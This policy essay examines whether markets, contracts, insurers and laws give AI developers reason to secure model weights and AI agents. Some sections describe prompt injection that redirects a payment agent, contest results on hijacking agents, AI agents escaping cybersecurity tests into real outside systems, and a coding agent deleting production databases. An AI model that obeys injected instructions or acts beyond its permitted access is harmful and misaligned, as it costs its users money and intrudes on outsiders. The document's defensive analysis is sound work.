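Government agencies are the customers most likely to care about the security of model weights, since those that use a model for sensitive work want to keep it from foreign spies. But a developer can lose government customers over an unrelated dispute, which makes the prospect of keeping them a weaker reason to invest in security. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

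Developers also have to consider government regulation. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed worldwide export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended access for every customer until the department lifted them (as Zhou recounts from the filing). Managers who remember this have a strong legal reason, rather than a market one, to avoid looking careless.

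Insurers did a lot to improve car security by comparing models and charging more to cover the ones that thieves favored. They can't easily do this for frontier AI, because there are only a few developers and no record of past thefts to base premiums on. Anthropic also warns in its filing that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, could cover. An insurer that caps its exposure has less reason to care about damage above the cap.

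### How strong an attacker should a developer be able to stop?

RAND, an American research institute, divides protection for model weights into five security levels, each meant to withstand stronger attackers than the one below it. The table follows Ladish's description of the levels.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Individuals making random attempts |
| SL2 | Opportunistic criminals, such as those who send out ransomware or mass phishing emails |
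| SL3 | Organised and fairly well-resourced groups that do not work for a state |
| SL4 | A less capable state, or a leading state with more important targets |
| SL5 | A leading state that makes stealing the weights a priority |

SL3 is already hard to reach. In 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ stole source code and 71,000 employees' login details from the chipmaker Nvidia. Ladish thought it was only a slight exaggeration to call the group teenagers. They got into Nvidia by deceiving people and didn't need any previously unknown software flaws. They also broke into Microsoft and into Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses.

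An attacker at the top of the scale has far greater resources. Brundage cites a reported cost of around $1 billion for Stuxnet, the attack that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Customers of NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells hacking software to governments, could take over an iPhone by sending it a message the owner didn't have to open. A developer that wants to reach SL5 has to assume that such an attacker will get into some employees' phones and laptops, and that an employee may be a spy.

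The top levels therefore depend on keeping the weights safe even after an attacker gets inside. RAND's full report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), proposes isolated networks for work that needs the weights themselves, limits on how fast data can leave, and special hardware that runs a model without revealing its weights. The hardware would be a little like the security chip in a phone, which protects the owner's secrets even if an attacker controls the rest of the phone. Ladish noted that RAND thought the necessary research might take as long as five years.

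Brundage is optimistic about limits on outgoing data because the weights are so large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, while a thousand-word answer takes up about 6 kilobytes. A busy data centre sending out 10,000 such answers a second would need about nine hours to send as much data as the model contains. A thief who had to hide in 1 percent of that traffic would need nearly 39 days, which would give the company time to notice. Software at the edge of the data centre could also reject anything that did not look like an ordinary answer.

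He would also require approval from several people before anyone moves the weights, have well-funded teams of hired attackers test the defenses regularly, and post guards to watch everyone near the chips. Few employees need to handle the weights directly, since most can do their work by sending the model questions. That makes weights easier to guard than research ideas, which an employee can remember and pass on in a sentence or two.

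### Where do developers stand?

In February 2024 Ladish guessed that most developers were between SL2 and SL3. He had left Anthropic in 2022, so this was an informed outsider's view, and it is now nearly three years old. About a year later Brundage wrote that developers were doing what they thought they could afford, which would not stop the most sophisticated states. Some companies said they were working towards being able to stop those states, and others did not aim to.

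More recent evidence is indirect. In a November 2026 announcement, Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's security did not yet meet the standard the company wanted for its next generation of models, but he did not say which of RAND's levels that standard corresponds to. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what the field needed most. Their ten most important priorities include confidential computing, which protects data inside a chip while the chip is using it, and a tamper-proof device for holding weights. Their high place on a list of work still to do suggests that these tools are not yet ready for the largest models.

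Developers' published commitments are also conditional. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended protection as high as SL4 for models that could automate AI research, but added that the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers did the same. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, updated two months later, required stronger security for more dangerous models, but said that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both companies had a point, since one developer's precautions achieve less if a thief can steal a similar model from another. But commitments like these are weakest under intense competition, when the public most needs them.

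Anthropic narrowed one of its security commitments shortly before having to meet it. Its policy had required that models above a certain capability level be protected from a broad range of thieves, including many of its own employees. In May 2025 the company changed the policy so that it no longer required protection against employees with access to the systems that process the weights. About a week later it announced that it was applying the standard to a new model. Anthropic considered the change minor. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that outsiders could not tell how small it was, because the company had not said how many employees could get that access.

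It may have been reasonable to admit that stopping such insiders was too hard for now. The episode still shows the limits of a voluntary standard, because the company that has to meet the standard can also rewrite it, which a carmaker can't do with R155.

### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. A year later, there is still no confirmed public case of an attacker breaking into a leading developer and taking a frontier model's weights.

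Weights have also leaked through people whom the developer had allowed to have them. In early 2023 Meta shared the first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted it on the message board 4chan. A year later an employee of an early customer of the French company Mistral leaked a version of one of Mistral's models. The leaks did little visible harm to either company, and Meta published the weights of its next version itself. But the leaked models were much less capable than those of 2026, so these cases are weak evidence about the consequences of a theft today.

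The best-known insider case involved secrets about AI data centres rather than weights. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied confidential files about the chips and software in the company's data centres to a personal account in 2022 and 2023, while working with Chinese technology companies. A federal jury convicted him in January 2026. He took files for about a year even though Google had valuable secrets to protect, plenty of money and some of the best security staff in the world.

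The absence of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. According to Ladish, most attacks by states are never detected. He compared leaked lists of the US National Security Agency's targets with publicly known attacks, and most of the targets did not appear in those attacks. In 2024, he expected that somebody had already stolen weights from an AI company. A spy agency has a strong reason to keep a theft secret, because a developer that learned of it could fix the vulnerability and cut off the agency's access to the next model.

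The victim of a theft may also keep it quiet. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology, but not the models themselves. OpenAI told its employees and board, but the public didn't learn of the breach until more than a year later, when *The New York Times* published *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets* (2024). This is close to what Brundage describes, since customers and investors could not react to a breach they didn't know about.

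The lack of reported thefts is less reassuring if few thefts become public. Someone might start with a 50 percent estimate that a state has already stolen frontier weights. If 20 percent of such thefts become public, hearing of none should lower that estimate only to 44 percent. If 80 percent become public, it should fall to 17 percent. Car theft is different because nearly every owner notices that the car is gone.

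### Does distillation make the weights less worth guarding?

A competitor may be able to copy much of a model without breaking into anything. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, although Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

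A developer gains less by guarding its model's weights if rivals can copy the model through distillation. If exclusive control of a model were worth $10 billion, and competitors would take $6 billion of that this way whatever the developer did, protecting the weights would save at most $4 billion. The public's loss from theft does not shrink by the same proportion, because a stolen copy has all the dangerous abilities of the original, which a distilled copy may lack.

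Brundage thinks people overstate what distillation can do. He had seen no proof that the Chinese company DeepSeek partly distilled its R1 model from OpenAI's o1, and even if it did, R1 scored below OpenAI's best models on various tests. Chinese models have improved a lot since he wrote that, but nobody outside these companies knows how much of the improvement came from distillation.

Developers have a stronger market incentive to stop distillation than espionage, because distillation costs them sales and happens through their own service, where they can look for suspicious accounts. If they succeed, stealing the weights could become more attractive. A reader of StanislavKrym's post argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had made distillation much harder for Chinese companies, and that weight security mattered more as a result. A greater risk of theft gives a developer more reason to protect its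 weights, but only if the developer would bear the losses.

### Can any company hold off a leading state on its own?

Governments have often failed to protect their own secrets from other governments. Chinese hackers stole 22 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, including applications for security clearances. They also stole plans for the F-35 fighter, partly by breaking into less secure companies that worked on it and using that access to get further in. The American government had about as strong a reason as anyone could have to prevent both thefts, so motive alone is not enough. A frontier developer depends on a similar range of suppliers, including cloud companies, chipmakers and the volunteers who maintain free software.

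Gekker and colleagues conclude that the threats AI developers face from states "exceed what any single company can address alone". They call for governments to share classified intelligence with developers, help vet employees, and pay for security measures that a company cannot justify commercially. Some of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from these recommendations. The paper discloses this, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. Economic reasoning also supports the argument, because a company that invents a better way to protect weights receives only part of the benefit if its competitors can copy it.

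Brundage uses the same reasoning to explain why he is not a "security doomer", his half-joking name for people who think that protecting AI from states is impossible or not worth the trouble. Nuclear weapons have to be ready for use, yet nobody has stolen and detonated one. For decades, the companies that vouch for the identity of websites have routinely protected secret keys that would be worth billions of dollars to a thief. He thinks a developer needs only enough security to make stealing a model more expensive than building one, and that governments can help by funding research that every developer can use.

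His comparisons show that useful things can be very hard to steal when somebody pays to protect them, though neither comparison is exact. States built and paid for the protection around nuclear weapons. A secret key is a tiny file that can sit inside a small device, while a frontier model runs on thousands of chips at once.

Some of that help could make developers worse at their work. Many people who build frontier models in the United States are not citizens, so requiring everyone to have a security clearance would force out staff the companies can't replace. A law that simply ordered developers to reach SL5 would not work either, as long as some of the technology needed for it does not exist.

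Ladish estimated that existing incentives might take most developers to SL3 and a few to SL4, but not to SL5. This is only one expert's judgement, and Anthropic has since shown more willingness to accept delays than he might have expected, but the estimate fits what the companies have done so far. A developer loses a lot if a criminal gang steals its model and the news gets out, but it may lose very little if a foreign intelligence agency steals the model secretly, which is the hardest kind of theft to prevent.

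## Do the firms that build and use AI agents have reason to secure them?

A developer may never learn that somebody has copied its weights, but a business whose AI agent pays the wrong person usually finds out when the real supplier asks to be paid. The market incentive to secure agents should therefore be stronger than the incentive to secure weights. But several firms share control of an agent, and the firm that loses the money may not be the one best able to prevent the loss.

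### Who could stop a misdirected payment, and who pays for it?

Suppose a furniture maker uses an agent to buy timber. The agent reads emailed invoices and pays them from the company's bank account. A large AI developer provides the model, and a smaller firm supplies the tool that connects it to the email and the bank. A fraudster uses prompt injection to make the agent send $40,000 to the wrong account. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

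| Party | What it controls | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | How easily hidden instructions fool the model | Perhaps a customer |
| Tool supplier | Which actions need a person's approval by default | Perhaps a customer |
| Furniture maker | What the agent can reach and how much it can pay | $40,000 |
| Furniture maker's customers | Almost nothing | Time, if their orders are late |
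| Timber supplier, an outsider | Almost nothing | Use of the money until the furniture maker pays again |

The furniture maker could have prevented this loss most easily, by phoning the supplier whenever an invoice gives a new bank account. If it makes 120 such calls a year and each takes five minutes of a $60-an-hour employee's time, the calls cost $600 a year. Without them, a 5 percent yearly chance of losing $40,000 means an expected loss of $2,000 a year. Calls that catch nine frauds in ten would reduce that loss by $1,800.

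The model provider could protect many businesses at once. If a million businesses face the same risk, and the provider halves it for a year by spending $50 million on extra training, that prevents $1 billion in expected losses. Each dollar spent on training prevents $20 in losses, compared with $3 for each dollar spent on the phone calls. Even if every business already makes the calls, the training prevents another $100 million in losses.

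The furniture maker can also limit the damage by giving the agent fewer permissions. An agent has excessive permissions when it can do more than its job requires. For payments, the risk is roughly:

expected loss = number of attacks × chance that each succeeds × amount the agent can pay out

If the furniture maker lowers the limit on payments to new accounts from $40,000 to $2,000, its expected loss falls by 95 percent, as much as if the model became 20 times harder to fool. But good tools for setting such limits may still be scarce. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked better frameworks for agents' permissions as the third-highest priority in AI security.

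Standard contracts leave the furniture maker with nearly all the loss. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers get the service "as is" and cannot recover indirect losses such as lost profits. For other losses, they can generally recover no more than the fees they paid in the previous 12 months. If the furniture maker paid its model provider $3,000 and its tool supplier $1,200 in that period, and both contracts had this cap, it could recover at most $4,200, about a tenth of what it lost. It would also have to prove that both firms were legally at fault.

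The limits can be lower for test versions of products. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap its liability for these at $1,000 or a year's fees, whichever is less. Anthropic also takes no responsibility for features from third parties, so a customer would have to pursue the supplier of a faulty feature separately.

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's standard services agreement has a similar liability cap, with an exception for gross negligence. If OpenAI fails to provide the security measures it promised, a customer can also claim indirect losses, but the cap still applies. A customer must also cover OpenAI's costs if an outsider sues over an application the customer built. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, make users of its agentic features responsible for what those agents do, including purchases and payments. Merchants who supply product listings to OpenAI can recover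 even less, because the *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* cap OpenAI's total liability to them at $1,000.

Other suppliers have similar terms. Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* cites figures from TermScout, a contract-data company, showing that 88 percent of AI vendors cap their own liability, compared with 81 percent of online software vendors in general. Only 38 percent of the AI vendors cap the customer's liability. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the Liability Gap Your Contracts May Not Cover* (2026) warns that many technology contracts exclude the losses a defective agent is most likely to cause, such as lost profits and lost data.

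These caps may be reasonable. A provider that charges $3,000 a year cannot easily insure payments whose size it does not control, and a business that expected a full refund would have less reason to check its invoices. If the provider took on the loss, it would probably charge more. For this reason, moving existing liability from firms to their provider leaves safety unchanged in Tsoy's model of the AI market.

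But because of the caps, the provider's incentive to make its model harder to fool comes mostly from customers, and it works only if they can tell which models are harder to fool.

### How easily can attackers hijack agents?

The largest public measurements come from contests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. In one of the 41 scenarios, attackers tried to make an agent hide a message about an important deadline when it summarised a user's email. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its answer to the user.

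Contestants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3 percent of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly harder to hijack, so a business could not assume that the most capable model was the safest.

Even the lowest rate could be a problem if attackers can keep trying. If each fraudulent email had an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who sent 200 would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. At 8.5 percent, about 11 emails would give roughly the same chance. Real attempts are not independent, since if one message fails, similar ones will probably fail too. A business might also notice the emails.

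The contest also made attacks easier than they would normally be, because contestants could read the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for this kind of attack, not an estimate of how often it happens. But contestants had only one turn to influence the agent, while a criminal might build up to a fraud over several messages.

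*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models. More than 62,000 of the attacks succeeded, or about 3.4 percent. The organisers then tested models with a selected set of attacks. Models broke the rules on 20 to 60 percent of the tasks after a single attempt, and most models did so on nearly all tasks within ten attempts.

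The two contests counted different things as success, so their similar overall rates do not mean that security stayed the same between them. Newer models have since replaced those tested in both contests, so the results are better evidence that no developer had solved the problem by early 2026 than of how secure today's agents are.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and other developers helped with the 2026 contest. They received data about successful attacks on their own models and allowed the organisers to publish each model's results, so they had some incentive to find their weaknesses and accept public comparison. But Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several companies' models, which suggests that the weakness lies in how these models follow instructions. Perhaps no single developer knows how to fix that, even if its customers would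 pay a lot for a fix.

### Can buyers tell which agents are secure?

The contests compared models, but a business buys a complete agent, including its tools, default permissions and safeguards. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information about 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. They read documentation, websites and published papers, tried demos where they could, and gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes. They did not test how the agents behaved.

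| What a buyer could find | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| At least one compliance standard, such as ISO 27001 | 25 |
| A bug bounty or a programme for reporting flaws | 18 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

Companies may test their agents without publishing the results, but that leaves buyers in much the same position as Akerlof's used-car buyers.

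Staufer and colleagues found the least public information about agents for businesses, with nothing for 66 percent of the safety questions, compared with 44 percent for agents in chat products. This is surprising if business customers are the buyers most likely to demand evidence, but they may get it privately. OpenAI, for example, will give a business customer its latest audit reports once a year on written request. The customer must keep those reports confidential, so it cannot share them to help other buyers compare suppliers.

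The certificates suggest that business buyers have influence. ISO 27001 covers how an organisation manages information security. No general American law requires a software company to hold an ISO 27001 certificate, so companies probably pay for audits mainly because customers ask for them. But a company could manage its passwords and staff access very well and still sell an agent that pays a fraudulent invoice. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, as vendors did under the Common Criteria.

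Certifiers of AI agents would ideally test the product in use, and would need to renew the certificate when the model or its tools changed. That is harder than crash-testing a car. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, lets business customers set up their own agents and decide which actions need approval, so two companies could buy the same product and face very different risks. A test of the default settings would still be useful, because many customers will never change them.

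Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, solve part of this problem by giving researchers a reason to report a weakness instead of selling it. They work best for ordinary flaws that a developer can fix permanently. But if a developer trains its model to reject one deceptive message, a slightly different message may still work.

### Who suffered when agents went wrong in 2026?

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta also disclosed attacks by agents that escaped controlled tests. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered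 three companies' systems.

The developers ran these agents themselves, so they controlled the model, its permissions and the test environment. They were much better placed to prevent the incidents than the companies whose systems the agents entered, which had no part in the tests. Claims Journal found no reported damage from the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta incidents, but the affected companies presumably had to investigate them, and any costs of doing so were an externality.

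The developers faced consequences too. They attracted bad publicity, and the training pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI were expensive enough to give both companies a reason to test more carefully. They also disclosed the incidents, which suggests they saw some value in being open or expected the news to come out anyway. An ordinary business whose agent entered someone else's system would attract less attention and might not notice the intrusion.

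In other cases, the business using the AI suffered directly. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) reports that a coding agent deleted production databases at PocketOS Software in April 2026. A software company has reason to protect its own databases even without a law, but a mandate or a better default setting could still help if the company underestimated what its agent might do.

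Strong incentives also failed to protect Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The Record reported that hackers stole about $6.3 billion from it in October 2026, in an attack that involved hijacking one of its own AI tools, and that the FBI blamed North Korea. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the AI tool was the only new element in the attack. The theft is therefore weak evidence about agents in particular, but it shows that a business with strong reasons to be careful can still lose billions.

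### Can business customers demand better protection?

The case for relying on markets is stronger for agents than for model weights. Businesses that use agents bear much of the loss when a payment goes to the wrong recipient. They also buy these products repeatedly, often employ people who understand security, and can switch suppliers. A customer on Anthropic's standard terms can end the contract at any time. Nine of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index let users choose among models from different providers, so some businesses can switch models without replacing the agent.

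Switching models could make a large difference, since the contest showed a 17-fold gap between the hardest and easiest models to hijack, close to the 20-fold improvement the furniture maker got by lowering its payment limit. If customers act on results like these, a developer with a poor score could lose sales quickly. Customers will need new results often, though, and Dziemian and colleagues plan quarterly updates.

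Large customers can also ask for better contracts. Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* (2026) reports that sophisticated buyers are pushing for performance warranties and for rights over how suppliers govern their systems. The law firm's *AI Deliverables and Liability* (2026) suggests dividing risk according to who controls it, so that a supplier of AI-written code would be responsible for a vulnerability present on delivery, while the customer would be responsible if it changed the code without retesting it. The contract can also set a higher liability cap for particular risks.

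This division is sensible but would not settle every case. If the furniture maker's agent pays a fraudulent invoice, the provider could rightly say that the customer should have limited payments, and the customer could rightly say that the model should not have followed the instructions. They could agree in advance that the provider covers the loss if the customer used an approved payment limit. That would give the customer a reason to set the limit and the provider a reason to make the model harder to trick.

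The furniture maker probably lacks the bargaining power to get such a clause. It would still benefit if a large bank persuaded the provider to make its model safer, because the provider would probably sell them both the same model. But if the provider gave the bank only a higher liability cap or an extra approval step, the furniture maker would gain nothing.

Customers mainly bargain over their own losses. If a hijacked agent sends fraudulent emails to strangers, the business that runs it may lose very little, just as the owners of home computers lost little when attackers used their machines to flood websites in 2000. Some outsiders, such as the timber supplier, will have their own contracts with the business and can complain or refuse to deal with it, but strangers who receive the emails have no such influence.

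### Will insurers reward businesses that secure their agents?

An insurer could do some of the checking that small businesses cannot do themselves. If the furniture maker's phone calls cut its expected loss from $2,000 to $200, an insurer could lower its premium by up to $1,800. The full discount would be three times the cost of the calls, and the firm would get it every year, even if no one ever tried to defraud it.

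That only works if the policy covers the loss. The insurer AXA XL named four kinds of AI-related loss, including payment fraud and an outage at a major AI provider. Hinton (2026) notes in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* that these involve different policies, but that AXA XL did not say which policy would pay for each. Zhu (2026) likewise argues in *Insurance of Agentic AI* that agents' risks do not fit neatly into the usual categories.

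Traditional cyber policies often require a recognisable security event, such as someone entering a system without permission. The furniture maker's agent had permission to make payments, so an insurer might dispute the claim even though a fraudster had misled the agent. A costly mistake that involved no attacker would be even harder to claim for. Claims Journal reports that some insurers may not treat a costly decision by a properly working agent as a cyber loss.

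Sasha Romanosky, who measured the cost of breaches for the 2016 study, and Celine Robinson examined the insurance market for RAND in 2026. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) reports that they found some insurers exclude AI losses, some explicitly cover them, and most have policies that do neither. A customer with such a policy may be covered, but might have to argue with the insurer to be paid.

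The exclusions that have attracted the most attention would not affect the furniture maker's $40,000. These standard wordings, introduced in January 2026, apply to bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes things like libel. They matter more to people harmed by an agent, because a business without liability cover may be unable to compensate them. Another insurer, Berkley, has a much broader exclusion for policies that protect company directors and professional firms.

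It is not clear how many insurers will use these exclusions. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, who expects them to spread quickly but says that customers may prefer insurers without them. An exclusion gives a business more reason to prevent losses, because it has to bear them itself, but the business may also lose an insurer's advice on how to prevent them.

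Some insurers are instead choosing to cover AI risks. In March 2024, Coalition added explicit cover for fraudulent payment instructions, including those that use faked voices or video, which is close to what happened to the furniture maker. Munich Re covers several kinds of AI failure, and specialist firms such as Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sell separate AI policies.

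Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect this market to grow as cyber insurance did, and consider fears about whether AI can be insured exaggerated or unwarranted. Cyber insurance also began as a small product, but Munich Re estimated its worldwide market at nearly $15 billion in 2025 and expects it to reach about $28 billion by 2030.

But growth in sales would not mean that premiums reward good security. Insurers have few past claims to show how much a payment limit or a better model reduces losses. Lawsuits have not helped much either, because 150 of the 249 generative-AI cases that RAND examined were about intellectual property or how developers trained their models. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports AIUC's estimate that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI sits in conventional policies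 that do not mention AI, where it is "largely unpriced". AIUC sells specialist cover and benefits if insurers worry about this, but the lack of pricing is a real problem because a business that pays the same premium whatever its agent can do gets no discount for limiting the agent.

Businesses that rely on a supplier's insurance should also read the policy. Honigman's *AI Insurance Gap* warns that requiring a supplier to carry insurance can give customers false comfort, because the policy may not cover an AI claim.

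Insurers also worry about many customers suffering a loss at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of losing $40,000 through its AI agent. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will rarely get more than 130, which would cost $5.2 million. If all the agents use the same model and one attack works on every business, there might be a 99 percent chance of no claims and a 1 percent chance of 10,000. The average cost is $4 million a year in both cases, but in the second the insurer could owe $400 million in a single year.

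Nearly all the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so losses that hit many firms at once are plausible. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who worked on the AIUC report, warned of "aggregated, systemic, correlated" losses. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* compares the situation to terrorism insurance after the attacks of September 2001, when more than $40 billion in insured losses led insurers to restrict cover until governments agreed to share the risk. Insurers may therefore learn to reward individual firms for precautions, such as a furniture maker checking its invoices, but refuse to cover an attack that hijacks thousands of agents at once.

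## What does the law now require of AI firms, and what else could fill the gap?

Customers and insurers mostly look after their own losses, so neither gives an AI firm much reason to protect strangers. Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that cover the security of model weights, so market incentives are no longer the only pressure on the largest developers. But the American laws mostly require a company to publish a security plan and follow it, without specifying how good the plan has to be.

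### What must developers do to protect their weights?

California's SB 53 law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires these companies to publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. Among other things, the framework must describe their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against outsiders and their own staff.

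The phrase echoes a voluntary pledge that leading developers made in 2023, recorded in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copy California's wording almost exactly. The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach.

| Law | Firms covered | Duty to protect weights | Start | Enforcer | Maximum fine |
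|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Publish a plan and follow it | January 2026 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | Publish a detailed plan and follow it | January 2027 | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois Act | Same | Publish a plan, follow it and hire a yearly auditor | January 2028 | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
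| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Ensure "adequate" protection | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | European Commission | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Digital Policy Alert records that the governor of Illinois signed the state's Act on 6 July 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must register with the state from that date, but they do not have to publish a plan or hire an auditor until a year later.

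Under all three state laws, a developer that promises very little can comply by keeping its promise. It can also lower its standards, as Anthropic did in 2025 for protection against theft by some of its own employees. SB 53 would allow such a change as long as the company published it with a justification within 30 days. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised the law's lack of a minimum standard.

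The New York legislature's original bill went further. By that group's account, it required "reasonable" cybersecurity protections, a standard a court could have used to judge a weak plan. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's and signed them in March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version also omits outside audits and has lower fines than the original proposal.

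New York does have a regulator that can write rules, a new office in its Department of Financial Services. The department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law lets the office add reporting and publication requirements, but it is less clear whether the office could require a particular level of protection.

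Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee cannot depend on the result. Although the developer still chooses the auditor, these rules should make the audits more trustworthy than Common Criteria tests. But the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has complied with the law and its own plan, and does not have to decide whether the plan would stop a spy.

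The EU's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for models with systemic risk and for the physical infrastructure they run on. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers that already had such a model on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

A code of practice from July 2025 explains what "adequate" might mean. Companies that sign it must say which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outside groups that do not work for a state, but they can decide whether to aim for protection against the strongest states. They must then take measures such as encrypting stored weights, restricting access and hiring experts to try to break in. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, but it must still comply with the Act.

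The fines differ greatly in size. In the earlier invented example, a $1 billion security programme saved the developer only $375 million, so a fine would have to make up the other $625 million. The largest state fine, $3 million, is less than half a percent of that. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, the European fine could reach $900 million, which would be enough if the company expected at least a 70 percent chance of paying it.

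### Do these laws cover AI agents?

The state laws cover catastrophes, which they define as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The furniture maker's $40,000 payment to a fraudster is 25,000 times smaller than that dollar threshold. The laws also regulate only the model's developer, so they place no duty on the firm that connected the agent to a bank account or the business that gave it too much access.

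European law covers more agents. The Cyber Resilience Act already requires makers to report flaws that attackers are using. From 11 December 2027, it will also require products to have appropriate security and safe default settings. A coding agent installed on a customer's laptop would probably count as a product, along with any remote service it needs to work, but an agent used only through a website probably would not. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

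That Act also prohibits selling a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Every leading model in the 2026 hijacking contest was vulnerable to some prompt injections. If regulators treated that weakness as a known exploitable vulnerability, companies might be unable to sell agents at all. More likely, regulators will accept the weakness if the supplier limits the damage, for example by requiring a person to approve payments to new accounts.

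The AI Act separately requires appropriate cybersecurity for AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, though the Commission proposed delaying those rules in late 2025. The rules would not normally cover an agent that orders timber.

### What has the US federal government done?

As of early December 2026, no federal law required developers to protect their weights to any particular level. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that encourages developers to let the government examine new models before release. The order does not require this and expressly rules out mandatory licensing (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Three agencies use a classified test of a model's hacking abilities to decide which models the scheme covers, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

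The White House finished the details of this voluntary scheme in August but had not published them by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so competitors and customers could not tell what a developer had agreed to.

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House. It calls for internal controls, independent audits and a board-level committee to review progress. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding", but that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

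In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the agreement "in many ways a positive step" but thought it left other questions unanswered. A supporter of the strong version of the market claim could cite the agreement as evidence that companies will regulate themselves, but the companies signed it at the White House after a summer of publicised break-ins by their own models, so customers were hardly the only influence.

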